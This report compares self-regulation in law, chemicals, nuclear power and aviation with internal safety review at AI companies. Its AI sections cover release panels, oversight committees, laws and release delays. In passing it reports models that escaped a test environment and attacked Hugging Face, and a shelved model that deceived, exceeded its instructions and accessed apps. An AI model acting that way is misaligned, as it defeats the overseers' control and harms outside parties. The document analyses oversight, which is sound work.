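The Legal Services Board hired Carson McDowell, a Northern Ireland law firm that the SRA does not regulate, to review the Axiom Ince case (Legal Services Board, *Enforcement action begun against SRA following Axiom Ince review*). The same firm later reviewed the SSB case. The Board gave the SRA binding directions in May 2025, then a performance target and a public censure in March 2026. It called three such measures at once exceptional in the history of legal regulation (Legal Services Board, 2026). After PM Law collapsed, the Board decided to take further enforcement action (Legal Services Board, *LSB intensifies action to improve SRA performance and protect consumers*).

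The SSB case is good evidence that a body can fail to act even when the profession's own association doesn't run it. The SRA had the reports and handled them badly, so the usual explanation, that nobody complains, doesn't fit.

The Board may have been slow to notice. Mark Evans, the Law Society's president, complained that since 2022 the Board had relied on regulators to report on themselves, and so had formed a good opinion of the SRA while serious failures were under way (New Law Journal's *Super-regulator's 'light touch' criticised* (2026)). The Law Society has its own interest in this argument because it lost control of regulation, but it is right that an overseer who depends on a regulator's account of itself will learn of trouble late. The City of London Law Society, by contrast, warned that the Axiom Ince directions could lead to overregulation and make the English legal market less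 competitive (The Global Legal Post's *City lawyers raise ‘overregulation’ fears over LSB’s enforcement action against SRA*).

Three collapses can't show whether solicitors face stricter discipline than they did before 2007, because that would take comparable figures from before and after the reform. The new structure made the SRA's failures easier to expose, because the Board could order an investigation of the SRA without its consent. In California, by contrast, the bar itself commissioned both reviews of how it had handled Girardi.

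### A chemical industry code without penalties

Companies sometimes police each other through a trade association. Since AI companies are also firms, the record of these associations may be closer to their situation than the record of professional bodies for doctors or lawyers.

The American chemical industry's main association launched a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30% to 14% in ten years, partly because of the gas leak that killed thousands of people at Bhopal in India. Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so one firm's accident damaged the reputation of them all.

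Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's codes, which contained over 100 management practices. The codes required companies to reduce pollution but set no target amounts. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and moved at its own pace. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had not done so by the time King and Lenox studied it. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law partly explains this approach, since it limits how far rival companies can agree to punish each other.

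King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and predicted each plant's emissions from its size and type of production. A plant that emitted more than predicted counted as dirty for its kind. By this measure, the companies in the programme were dirtier than similar companies outside it and improved more slowly.

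The finding that members improved more slowly is uncertain. When King and Lenox compared each company with its own past, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But that test relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The data show no sign that the programme helped, and only weak evidence that it did harm.

Membership may have protected polluters, because a company could point to its commitments after an accident and outsiders found it harder to tell good members from bad ones. King and Lenox also considered a more innocent explanation, that members reported their emissions more carefully and so appeared to pollute more than they did.

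Later research, which better accounted for companies choosing whether to join, estimated that the programme raised toxicity-weighted emissions at members' plants by about 16% but cut accidents by more than two-thirds. Both results are plausible. An explosion can ruin the whole industry's reputation, so members had good reason to press each other about accidents, whereas few people notice one plant's routine emissions.

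By 2002 the industry had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. None of these studies tested that version.

### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

Under a 1995 EPA policy, companies that look for their own violations, disclose them and correct them can receive much lower penalties. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, used this policy to study when a commitment to self-regulate leads to real improvement. They examined industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003.

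Companies were more likely to keep their promise if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of penalties. Sites with a poor record were also significantly less likely to keep their promise.

Inspections helped and threats did not. Inspections make it more likely that someone will notice a broken promise, while a threat may attract companies that want only to avoid a penalty and will do as little as they can afterwards. Regulators may also have threatened the companies that were already least willing to change, in which case the threats did less harm than the result suggests.

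*Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (Government Executive, 2008) quotes an earlier study of the same policy by Toffel and Short. They found that sites which committed to police themselves had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution on average, and that regulators then scrutinised them less. Both effects were strong among sites with clean records, but they found no evidence of either among sites with a history of violations. Self-policing therefore seems to save inspectors time with companies that already behave fairly well, but to do little about the ones that worry people most.

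### Nuclear operators and the regulator behind them

America's nuclear operators are the best-known example of companies successfully policing each other. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nine months later the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company with a working commercial reactor joined.

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other companies, who spend around two weeks watching the operators work. INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5. The report is confidential, but the industry's chief executives hear each other's grades at a yearly meeting, where a bad grade is embarrassing.

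A bad grade also costs money, because the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. Operators have a further reason to care about each other's plants, because if one reactor has a catastrophic accident, federal law requires the owners of all the others to help pay for the damage, at well over $100 million per reactor.

INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that can close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice disclosed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

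The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed how much this backing mattered. INPO criticised the plant for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC closed it after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. While the closed plant was losing money, INPO told the owner's directors that management was still inadequate, and the company's chairman and president left in 1988.

American reactors produced less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, which suggests far fewer breakdowns. The sociologist Joseph Rees, who wrote a book about INPO, credits it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. But every operator belonged to INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members, and the NRC tightened its own rules in the same years. King and Lenox point out that the nuclear industry also had advantages that the chemical industry lacked, namely fewer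 companies and regulation that limited competition between them.

The system has also missed serious danger. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The damage had been growing for years, but neither INPO's visits nor the NRC's inspections had caught it. The NRC had also recently let the owner postpone a safety inspection.

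INPO defends its secrecy by arguing that staff speak more openly if their words will not appear in the press. That is plausible, but the secrecy leaves people who live near a plant unable to judge whether the reviewers are strict enough.

### Boeing's engineers as government inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets manufacturers do much of the certification work. At Boeing, company engineers approve designs on the FAA's behalf. The FAA used to appoint these engineers individually and deal with them directly. From 2009, Boeing chose them, and they reported to Boeing's managers.

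According to the US transportation department's inspector general, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing by November 2016, a few months before it certified the aircraft. The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down in response to a single sensor. Faulty readings set it off on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

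In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and considered the result catastrophic. A House committee that investigated the crashes found that at least four Boeing engineers who represented the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of engineers in that role reported undue pressure at work, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

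These engineers had the expertise that defenders of self-policing value, but Boeing controlled their careers, and delays to the MAX would have lost the company sales to Airbus. INPO's visiting reviewers, by contrast, could criticise a plant and then return to jobs with a different employer.

Delegation was only one cause of the disaster. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury acquitted the one prosecutors charged. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency made the grave mistake of letting the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came three months later.

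In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the engineers whom manufacturers choose and allowed penalties for managers who interfere with them. The FAA had taken back the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX in 2019, and it did the same for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it returned part of that work to Boeing, with the company and FAA inspectors issuing certificates in alternate weeks.

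## Who reviews safety inside AI companies, and what can they stop?

At the leading AI companies, safety reviewers mostly advise, and senior executives decide whether to release a model. OpenAI has the strongest formal check on its executives. A committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can stop a release, under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. But nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee, and as of September 2026 no public evidence showed that the committee had its own staff. Laws in California, New York and the European Union require companies to publish safety rules and report serious incidents, but leave them a lot of freedom to choose who enforces those rules.

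### How OpenAI's staff review a model

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that safety frameworks commonly include conditions for halting development and some internal oversight. The details differ a lot between companies, and OpenAI's are among the most fully documented.

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* covers three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. A model with High capability, which would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability, which could create a new kind of threat, needs safeguards while OpenAI is still developing it.

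A decision to release a model goes through five steps:

1. Staff test the model and write a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper testing.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff set out the planned safeguards and the remaining risk in a Safeguards Report.
4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or proposes stronger safeguards or a more limited release.
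5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision.

The chief executive also appoints the group's members and its chair, or delegates the job. Members serve for one year, so one who often opposes releases can be off the group within months without being dismissed. Under the framework, leaders can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". In the terms used for older self-policing bodies, the group investigates and the chief executive, who appoints its members, judges the case.

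The group still has some use, because a chief executive who overrules its written advice leaves a record, and OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish its test results and the reasoning behind its decision, with redactions where necessary. But it doesn't promise to publish the group's recommendation, so the public might never find out if the chief executive overruled the group.

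The group also depends on other staff for its evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over how OpenAI now organises that work. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, senior staff now handle each subject separately.

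OpenAI's staff do have one direct power to stop training or testing. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. It then expanded its automated monitoring of training and testing. If the system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI did not specify who decides when the activity can resume.

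### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a separate body that belongs to the nonprofit's board. OpenAI made it independent in September 2024 (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members then were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, Paul Nakasone, a retired general, and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left the committee that year.

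OpenAI's leaders brief its Safety and Security Committee on safety tests for major releases, and the committee can delay a release until they address its concerns. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the committee can also require reports and review the leaders' decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions.

At first these powers depended on OpenAI's own promises, and a restructuring the company proposed in December 2024 might have removed them. The plan would have turned its for-profit arm into a more conventional corporation. The nonprofit would have become a separate charity with no explicit role in AI safety, according to Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned over the plan.

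State attorneys general supervise charities, which gave California and Delaware a say. After about a year of review they agreed not to oppose a different plan, in which the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company. The company became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit business with a public mission written into its charter. The main conditions were:

- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
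- On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. This is in the signed agreement, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).
- The committee has a contractual right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. It can require safeguards, and it can stop a release.
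- The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can observe all its meetings.
- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the chair of the committee, must not sit on the company's board, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).
- The company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, and publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

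In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter, who leads OpenAI's safety committee, says it can ask for delays "until certain mitigations are met". He thought OpenAI's October 2025 agreements with two attorneys general largely confirmed the powers the committee already had. But before the agreements, OpenAI could have abolished the committee by itself, and now it would have to explain that to the attorneys general.

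Observers disagreed about how much this would matter. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told LAist that the committee was meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, which publishes the ranking of medical boards, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. Kolter has since testified that the committee formally requested two delays, which is some evidence against Weissman's view.

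### How independent is the committee?

In a review of OpenAI's compliance, Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out that OpenAI has never published the contract that gives the committee its right of approval, or explained which decisions count as "safety and security". These omissions matter most for training. The agreements plainly let the committee stop a release, but outsiders can't see the wording that determines whether it could also halt a training run or a dangerous test inside the company.

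Another weakness is that most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company board they are supposed to supervise. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy page that grades the company's compliance, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors, including Altman, are also directors of the company. The other two, Kolter and Paul Christiano, sit only on the nonprofit's board.

Some of them also have business ties to OpenAI. Bret Taylor chairs both boards and runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. D'Angelo, an original member of the safety committee, holds shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. Neither tie proves that anyone judged a safety question badly, but directors like these would find it hard to ignore what a long delay could cost them, even though the agreement tells them to disregard shareholders' financial interests.

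With Christiano's appointment in September 2026, OpenAI met the two-director rule about six weeks before the deadline. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI aligned with human interests. The OpenAI Foundation gave him a seat on the safety committee but made him only a non-voting observer on the company's board. He also advises the US government's AI standards centre, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

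In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that joining was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge the company by behaviour they can verify from outside. A director with those views is less likely than most to approve a release out of politeness. Christiano also has the technical knowledge that many public members of medical boards lack.

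Even experts need time and help to oversee a company, and the committee's members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain, a review by critics of OpenAI, found no public sign that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help them do this, although it had hired people to make grants. The nonprofit also had no chief executive. Taylor testified in 2026 that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". If both boards see their jobs that way, the committee will rely heavily on what the company's executives choose to tell it. The company may, however, give the committee help that it hasn't disclosed.

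Outside assessors could fill part of this gap. In November 2026 OpenAI began placing people from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce inside the company to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The programme has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. OpenAI's executives and directors still make the final decision on a release.

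### OpenAI's two frameworks

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses to comply with California's AI safety law and the EU's code of practice. The company's *Preparedness Framework* remains in force and, according to OpenAI (2026), includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

The new framework is broader than the old one, covering cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation such as election interference. OpenAI had removed persuasion from the *Preparedness Framework* in 2025. The new framework sorts the cyber, weapons and loss-of-control risks into three tiers, and defines a severe harm as one that contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI must not deploy the model.

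The new framework's obligations are weaker in other ways. Not For Private Gain calls the framework "watered-down" and lists several promises that appear only in the older document. The most important is to stop further development when a model reaches Critical capability, until the safeguards are good enough. The new framework also applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released. It covers models used inside the company only in some cases, where the risk is that the model evades oversight. This is a significant limit because the Hugging Face attack came from models under test.

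The criticism is less persuasive on outside testing, because OpenAI could avoid such tests under either framework. Under the new one, OpenAI "may" ask outside experts for help, which commits it to very little. The old one required outside testing only if OpenAI thought a release warranted it and a suitable tester was available.

OpenAI has named the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its official framework under California law, so breaking it can lead to a fine. Breaking a promise that appears only in the *Preparedness Framework* probably can't. It isn't completely clear which promises fall under the law, because the new framework refers readers to the old one for details of who makes release decisions.

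A company can also change its rules more easily than it can break them. At OpenAI, safety staff, lawyers and executives can all propose changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and the legal department runs the process. The safety committee sees material changes "for oversight", but they don't require its approval. OpenAI must publish these changes, with its reasons, within 30 days.

The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and makes a recommendation before they go to the chief executive. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase overall risk. Its safeguards must also remain stricter than the other developer's.

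OpenAI had expected to revise its *Preparedness Framework* before any model reached the Critical level, but didn't do so in time. On 1 September 2026, two weeks after promising a revision, it designated a model as Critical for the first time, because the model, Astra, could find and exploit unknown security flaws (*Path to Astra*). On 28 September, OpenAI was still working on a new framework that would require staff to document the safety of a major training run before continuing it (*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*). Reviewers would then examine a model's training as well as its release.

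### Anthropic's officer and its trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives one person much of the work that OpenAI gives to a group. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member, oversees the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, took the job in October 2024.

Under the May 2025 version of the policy, the officer and the chief executive decide together whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether to release it. Before going ahead, they must show their decision and the evidence to Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, but neither body has to approve it. The officer also has to approve relevant training decisions, so the role has more formal authority than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. But the officer is a co-founder and so clearly an insider, with a career and a fortune tied to the company.

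The same policy has a process for reporting noncompliance:

- Staff can report possible violations to the officer anonymously, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation.
- If the complaint is about the officer, it can go to a member of the board instead.
- Anthropic must investigate reports and take proportionate action on those it substantiates.
- The officer must promptly tell the board about any violation that creates a material risk of catastrophe, and update it regularly on other substantial cases.

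This process starts with a complaint about someone's conduct, so it is closer than a release decision to how a bar or medical board enforces its rules. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish how many complaints it receives or upholds, so outsiders can't calculate a sanction rate.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is Anthropic's main attempt to put outsiders in charge of board appointments. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, but they hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of its directors. Anthropic designed the arrangement so that they would eventually elect a majority. The trustees also choose their own successors.

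Anthropic's Trust can't veto a release. It could elect directors who would replace the chief executive, but that would take far longer than a launch decision. Shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agrees. OpenAI's committee can intervene more directly in a particular release, but Anthropic's trustees are more clearly separate from the company's owners.

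Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. In February 2026 it weakened that commitment, partly on the grounds that a company that paused alone might fall behind less careful rivals. The new policy gives the company's leaders fewer fixed rules and puts more weight on explaining risks in regular public reports, with outside review in some cases.

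### Google DeepMind and the others

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses councils of senior staff to review safety. Under its February 2025 framework, one or more corporate bodies must approve the company's response plan when a model approaches a dangerous level of capability. The framework's examples are the AGI Safety Council (led by co-founder Shane Legg), the Responsibility and Safety Council, and a compliance council in Google's wider organisation. Since September 2025, the framework has also required a safety review before some large-scale internal uses of powerful models.

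A council that approves plans has more formal power than a panel that only advises. But Google chooses the members, and the framework does not explain what happens if a council and the company's top executives disagree.

The remaining companies describe simpler arrangements in their 2025 frameworks. At Microsoft, the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision on models with dangerous capabilities. At Meta, senior leaders make these decisions, and the company promised to stop developing any model that reached its highest risk level until it could reduce the danger. xAI, now part of SpaceX, planned to make named employees responsible for particular risks and to shut a system down temporarily in some emergencies. None of these frameworks gave a board committee an explicit veto like OpenAI's.

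| | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 policy) | Google DeepMind's councils (2025 framework) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who serves | Members chosen by OpenAI's leaders | Directors of the nonprofit | One member of staff | Senior staff |
| Who appoints | Chief executive or delegate | Nonprofit | Company | Company |
| Information and staff | Reports from safety teams | Briefings from executives; no known staff | Safety reports and staff complaints | Test results and response plans |
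| Advises or decides | Advises | Can decide | Decides with the chief executive | Approve response plans |
| Can it delay a release? | Only by persuasion | Yes | Yes, by withholding approval | Yes, by withholding approval |
| Can it halt training? | Only by persuasion | Unclear | Yes, by withholding approval | Not specified |
| Who can overrule it? | Chief executive | Unclear | Not specified, but the board can change the policy | Not specified |
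| What becomes public? | Test results and the company's reasons | Only what OpenAI chooses to report | Summaries of safety reports | Safety reports on major models |

The company under review can also remove members or powers from most of these bodies. No company promises reviewers a fixed term long enough to protect those who make enemies. Judges on California's State Bar Court, by contrast, owe their jobs to people outside the profession.

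### What the law requires

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act is also binding. Companies can show they comply with its rules on the most powerful models by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

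| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal oversight | Publish a framework that describes internal governance, and follow it | Similar | Assign responsibility for risk at each level of management, with enough resources |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm |
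| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, with an anonymous internal channel at large companies | None of its own | Yes, under a separate EU directive |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53's main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and not make misleading statements about it. They must also send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. The law doesn't require an independent committee or give anyone inside the company the power to stop a release. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the law requires little more than "a voluntary safety plan of your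 choice" and honesty about it. He was accusing OpenAI of failing to meet even that standard.

This approach gives companies a reason to write modest rules, because a company that promises a strong internal veto can be fined for ignoring it and would face much less of that risk if it promised only a staff panel. OpenAI's use of a separate framework for legal purposes is consistent with this incentive, but doesn't prove that it was the motive.

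The EU code goes further by requiring a company to decide who oversees risk, who manages it, who monitors it and who checks that the system works, and to give them the money, staff and information they need. OpenAI has assigned the oversight role to the board of its Irish subsidiary. That satisfies a European need for a responsible body, but the chief executive in San Francisco, or someone the chief executive designates, still makes the release decisions.

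Incident reporting also has gaps. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape its controls also counts, but only if the episode shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. People could therefore dispute whether the law required a report of an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which injured nobody. California's attorney general is investigating that attack. OpenAI has since asked the state's governor for stronger rules, including independent audits and shutdown controls, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. In September it also announced a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

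California's whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large companies must let them report anonymously, update them every month on the investigation, and brief directors every quarter. These updates address a problem that DesRoches and colleagues found among doctors, some of whom kept quiet because they thought nothing would happen.

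AI safety staff often work closely with outside researchers, but the law doesn't clearly protect people who share information with them. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to its Safety and Security Committee and Safety Advisory Group. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied leaking to the press and said they had never knowingly gone beyond their jobs in dealing with outside organisations. They warned that colleagues were now afraid to speak, and asked OpenAI for clear rules on working with outsiders. The letter gives only their side. But a committee without its own investigators depends on employees who are willing to speak to it, so even an unfounded fear of dismissal could leave it less well informed.

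The penalties also differ greatly in size. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, 600 times California's maximum of $1 million for a single violation. Such a company takes in $1 million in less than half an hour, so in California the publicity and the threat of a wider investigation probably matter more than the fine. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) calls for a national framework that builds on the state laws, which would spare companies from following different rules in each state.

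## What have AI companies' internal reviewers stopped, and what have they missed?

AI companies have delayed or cancelled several models on safety grounds, and most of the known cases come from OpenAI. Its Safety and Security Committee formally asked for two delays before May 2026. In September the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in safety tests, but there is no public evidence that the committee made that decision. OpenAI's staff noticed warning signs weeks before its models attacked Hugging Face, but let the tests continue. Companies don't publish how many reviews they hold or how often executives overrule a reviewer, so outsiders can't work out how often internal reviewers act.

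### Two delays revealed in court

The public learned of the committee's two delays through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor. Musk accused Altman and the company of betraying OpenAI's charitable mission. Kolter, the committee's chair, testified on 12 May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay", according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. He said the committee had often caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

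The models, the committee's concerns and the length of the delays are still secret. Kolter joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, so both requests probably date from the 21 months before he testified.

His testimony is good evidence that the committee can slow a release, because he was under oath and describing decisions he had taken part in. But he was also a defence witness. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that he told the jury that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit before safety. The lack of pushback may mean that OpenAI's executives respect the committee, or that it asked only for delays they were willing to accept.

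Without the lawsuit, the two requests might have stayed secret. Six months earlier, Kolter had declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company confirmed it the same day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

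OpenAI probably gave up something by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026) explains in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. But deception and overreach are also more dangerous in a model that people leave to work alone.

News reports attribute the decision to OpenAI, with Jain explaining it. They don't mention a vote by the Safety and Security Committee or a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) called the decision "seemingly unilateral" and argued that a private company should not be the one to make it.

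Management most likely made the decision on the advice of Jain's staff, since the chief executive normally has the final say on releases. The committee may still have pressed for that decision, but crediting the committee with a third delay would be a guess.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* may not have required the company to shelve the model, because none of its thresholds concerns a tendency to deceive. If OpenAI applied a stricter standard than its written thresholds, it deserves credit, but outsiders can't check what that standard was or know whether the company will apply it next time.

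*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published later, in November, says that stricter requirements were slowing the company's releases. A newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out that month, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), so the cancellation did not delay the Astra series for long.

### The pause in August

OpenAI slowed work on the first Astra model in August, when its tests could not rule out Critical cyber capability. The *Preparedness Framework* required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

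This is the clearest public example of a safety framework slowing a company down. OpenAI had written the rule before it built the model, and it announced the result itself. It launched GPT-6 Astra in September, but the length of the delay is unclear because the company had not given a release date.

OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and held back its largest planned training run for longer. OpenAI says it restarted that run on 28 August, four days before it formally designated Astra as Critical. Its 18 August account of the pauses did not mention the Safety and Security Committee.

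Not For Private Gain gives OpenAI some credit for pausing but objects that the company had to improvise safeguards because its framework had never specified any for a Critical model. The criticism is fair, although improvising safeguards during a pause is safer than not pausing.

### Delays at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has held models back at least twice. It finished training the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public, according to Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). In April 2026 it released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because the model was very good at finding security flaws.

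Anthropic announced both decisions itself. The first came before it had a Responsible Scaling Policy, so that decision can't show whether the policy works. In the second, Anthropic chose a limited release, and the public doesn't know whether the Responsible Scaling Officer had to overcome opposition from colleagues.

There is no well-documented case of Google DeepMind's safety councils delaying a model. They may have done so privately, or asked for changes early enough that no launch date had to move. In the company's best-known lapse, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published its safety information only weeks later. It defended the delay by calling the early version experimental.

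### GPT-4 in India

Two early disputes at OpenAI concerned the Deployment Safety Board, a joint panel with Microsoft that was supposed to approve new models before release. The evidence for one dispute is much stronger than for the other.

In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India before the panel had approved it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test in *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (Roose, 2024). Microsoft first denied the story, then confirmed that it had run the test without prior review and said the panel had approved it afterwards.

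OpenAI's independent directors learned of the breach by chance. In *The Optimist* (2025), the journalist Keach Hagey describes how an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a long board meeting and asked about it. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had not mentioned the breach in the meeting.

The test seems to have done little harm, and Microsoft, not OpenAI, ran it. But it shows that a business partner with access to the model can bypass a release panel, and that directors may not hear about it from the executives they supervise.

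### GPT-4 Turbo

The second dispute, in 2023, was about something Altman said. According to Hagey, he told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the legal department had decided GPT-4 Turbo did not need to go before the panel. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, Jason Kwon, who could not explain how Altman had got that impression.

In the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further and alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. He put this to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired as an expert on nonprofits. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

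However, Piedmont Exedra reports that Molo had asked Schizer to assume the allegation was true. Schizer's answer is therefore an opinion about how boards should behave, not evidence that the model skipped its review. Hagey's account is better evidence that Altman misdescribed the legal advice.

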